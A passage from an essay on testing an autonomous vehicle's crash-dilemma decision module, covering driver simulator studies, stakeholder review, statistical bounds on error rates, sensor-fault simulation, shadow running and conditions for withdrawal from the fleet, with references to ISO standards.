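Some of the respondents would then face the same choices in a driving simulator. To separate preferences from reflexes and habits, the designer should warn them, let them practise, repeat each road layout with different people in the car's path, and vary the order.

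After each choice in the simulator, researchers would ask drivers what they saw and whether they stand by what they did, to find anything important that the survey left out. A driver who didn't notice the child provides no evidence about her preferences. If she saw everything, acted against her survey answer and would do so again, she may have responded to something that the questions didn't mention. If many drivers do this for the same reason, the designer should add the missing attribute to the survey and run it again. If drivers regret what they did, their survey answers may be a better guide to their considered views than their choices in the simulator.

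This stage also needs more participants than such studies have usually had. If 8 of 16 drivers act as they said they would, as in the school-bus experiment, the true share could be from about 25% to 75%. With 200 drivers, the range would narrow to about 43–57% if half of them did so.

### Showing people the decisions

Most survey respondents never find out what a model built from their answers would do. At this stage, reviewers would see the module's decisions, the predicted harm and the options it rejected. The reviewers should include pedestrians, cyclists, disabled people and others the rule puts at greater risk. ISO 39003 recommends workshops with affected parties, and its clause 6.4.4 includes the question of whether the people checking a vehicle's ethics are independent of the project and have the authority to require changes before release.

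Suppose reviewers examine 3,000 independent test cases and find no unacceptable decision. The true rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 cases would be (1 - p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

`p = 1 - 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001`

The designer could therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. She can approximate this limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases. If her plan allowed one unacceptable decision, she would need about 4,740 cases to make the same claim, and about 6,300 if it allowed two. She has to fix her plan in advance, because if she keeps adding cases until the module passes, she will eventually get a favourable result by chance.

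The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the crashes the car will meet, so 3,000 slight variations on 30 scenes wouldn't be enough. The limit also applies only to the error rate across all cases combined. If 1% of the cases involve a wheelchair user, reviewers have seen 30 such decisions, and the module could still get almost 10% of such cases wrong. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of ten types of crash, the designer would need 3,000 cases of each type.

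If reviewers recognise only 80% of unacceptable decisions, the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800. Fifteen reviewers who each spend a minute on each of 3,000 cases need 750 hours in total, so a computer should first reject any model that makes a decision on the forbidden list.

The reviewers should also see the decisions of a simple rule, without knowing which system made which decision. If they like the simple rule's decisions just as much, there is little reason to install a preference model. Jaques objects that a decision rule is a policy, so the reviewers should also see the totals it would produce for a whole fleet over a year. The checks in ISO 39003 similarly include considering what would happen if everyone had to follow the rule.

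If the module makes an unacceptable decision at this stage, its specification is wrong, however accurately the model predicts survey answers. The designer can correct the specification, but she then needs to test it on 3,000 new cases, because the old ones can show only that she has fixed the mistakes she already knew about.

### Simulation with faulty sensors

The tests so far give the module perfect information. In a closed-loop simulation, it would have to work from imperfect sensor readings, and its actions would change what happens next. If the simulated car swerves, the cyclist beside it may brake or swerve too. Engineers would hide pedestrians behind parked cars, add errors to speeds and positions, and delay some readings. They would also corrupt weights and disconnect sensors to see whether the car recovers from the kinds of fault ISO 26262 covers.

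The tests should also verify the software. For every simulated crash, engineers can calculate the correct decision from the specification and compare it with the module's. They should record how often sensor errors change the decision, and how often it changes from one planning cycle to the next. A car that keeps switching between two escape routes may take neither. ISO 39003 discusses this problem under the name of Buridan's ass, the animal in a philosophical story that starves because it can't choose between hay and water.

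Because real dilemmas are so rare, most of the simulations should be ordinary emergencies in which the car can avoid harming anyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 emergency in 10,000 is a real dilemma, and that the module detects all of these but also misclassifies 1 in 1,000 ordinary emergencies as dilemmas. In a million emergencies, it would take over in 100 real dilemmas and about 1,000 ordinary emergencies. In about ten out of eleven of these cases, it would be choosing whom to harm when the car could have avoided harming anyone.

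Whether a module passes should therefore depend on total harm across all emergencies, compared with the same car without the module. A module could make excellent choices in every real dilemma and still fail because of its false alarms. Making it harder to trigger would reduce false alarms, but it would then miss some real dilemmas. If it does well with perfect information but badly with realistic errors, a simpler rule may work better.

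### Shadow running

In shadow running, the module receives live sensor data on a working car and logs what it would have done while the existing software controls the car. The log should include every option the module considered and its score for each, since the winning option alone wouldn't show how close the decision was.

Shadow running is a good way to find false alarms. If the module predicts that every option will seriously hurt someone, but the car brakes and nobody is hurt, the module was probably wrong. Investigators can count that as an error without a moral theory, though they should allow for occasional cases where the car avoided harm by luck.

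The false-alarm rate has to be far lower than the 1 in 1,000 in the earlier example, which produced ten false dilemmas for every real one. At 1 in 100,000, there would be about one false dilemma for every ten real ones. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the fleet would have to record about 300,000 ordinary emergencies without a false alarm.

Testing the module's choices in real dilemmas this way is much harder. If a dilemma occurred once in every 100 million miles, again an invented figure, a fleet that drove 100 million miles a year would meet one a year and would need 3,000 years to collect 3,000. ISO/TS 5083 lists computing collision rates as one example of how to validate an automated driving system. That approach can work for a whole vehicle, but collisions that depend on the module's choice would be far too rare to reveal a bad decision rule.

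Engineers also can't tell from the log what would have happened if the car had followed the module's advice. They can replay the scene in a simulator, but the result depends on the simulator's assumptions about how other people would have reacted. Good results in shadow running show that the module doesn't interfere in ordinary traffic, but the evidence for its choices between victims still has to come from the survey, the reviewers and the simulations.

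A module that raised too many false alarms would go back to closed-loop simulation. If the logs contain road situations that the simulations lacked, the engineers should add them and repeat the tests, because the earlier results covered a different mix of emergencies from the one the car encounters.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Before the module controls any car, its operator would publish the conditions for switching it off. ISO/TS 5083 has sections on field monitoring, managing crashes and controlling changes during operation. The operator should investigate every activation of the module, even when nobody was hurt.

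One unacceptable decision should be enough to withdraw the module from the whole fleet. Suppose the tests put the rate of such decisions below 1 in 1,000, and the module takes control ten times a year across the fleet. If the tests were right, the chance of an unacceptable decision in the first year would be at most about 1%, so an early failure would much more likely mean that the tests missed something than that the operator was unlucky. Withdrawal is practical only if the car can drive safely without the module, so the fallback system has to be tested in the same simulations.

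The operator also has to monitor how people respond to the cars. ISO 39003 predicts that pedestrians on busy streets will quickly learn to make a cautious automated vehicle yield by stepping out in front of it. If a decision rule changes where people walk or cycle, it changes the mix of emergencies, and the earlier tests no longer describe the risk. Counting near-misses and crossings before and after deployment could reveal such a change before anyone is hurt.

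New weights create a new specification, even if the rest of the software stays the same. Under clause 11 of ISO 39003, updates to a vehicle's decision system must pass certification before installation. If a later survey showed that public opinion had changed, a model with new weights would have to repeat the computer check against the forbidden list, and every later stage whose result the change could affect, before the operator could install it.
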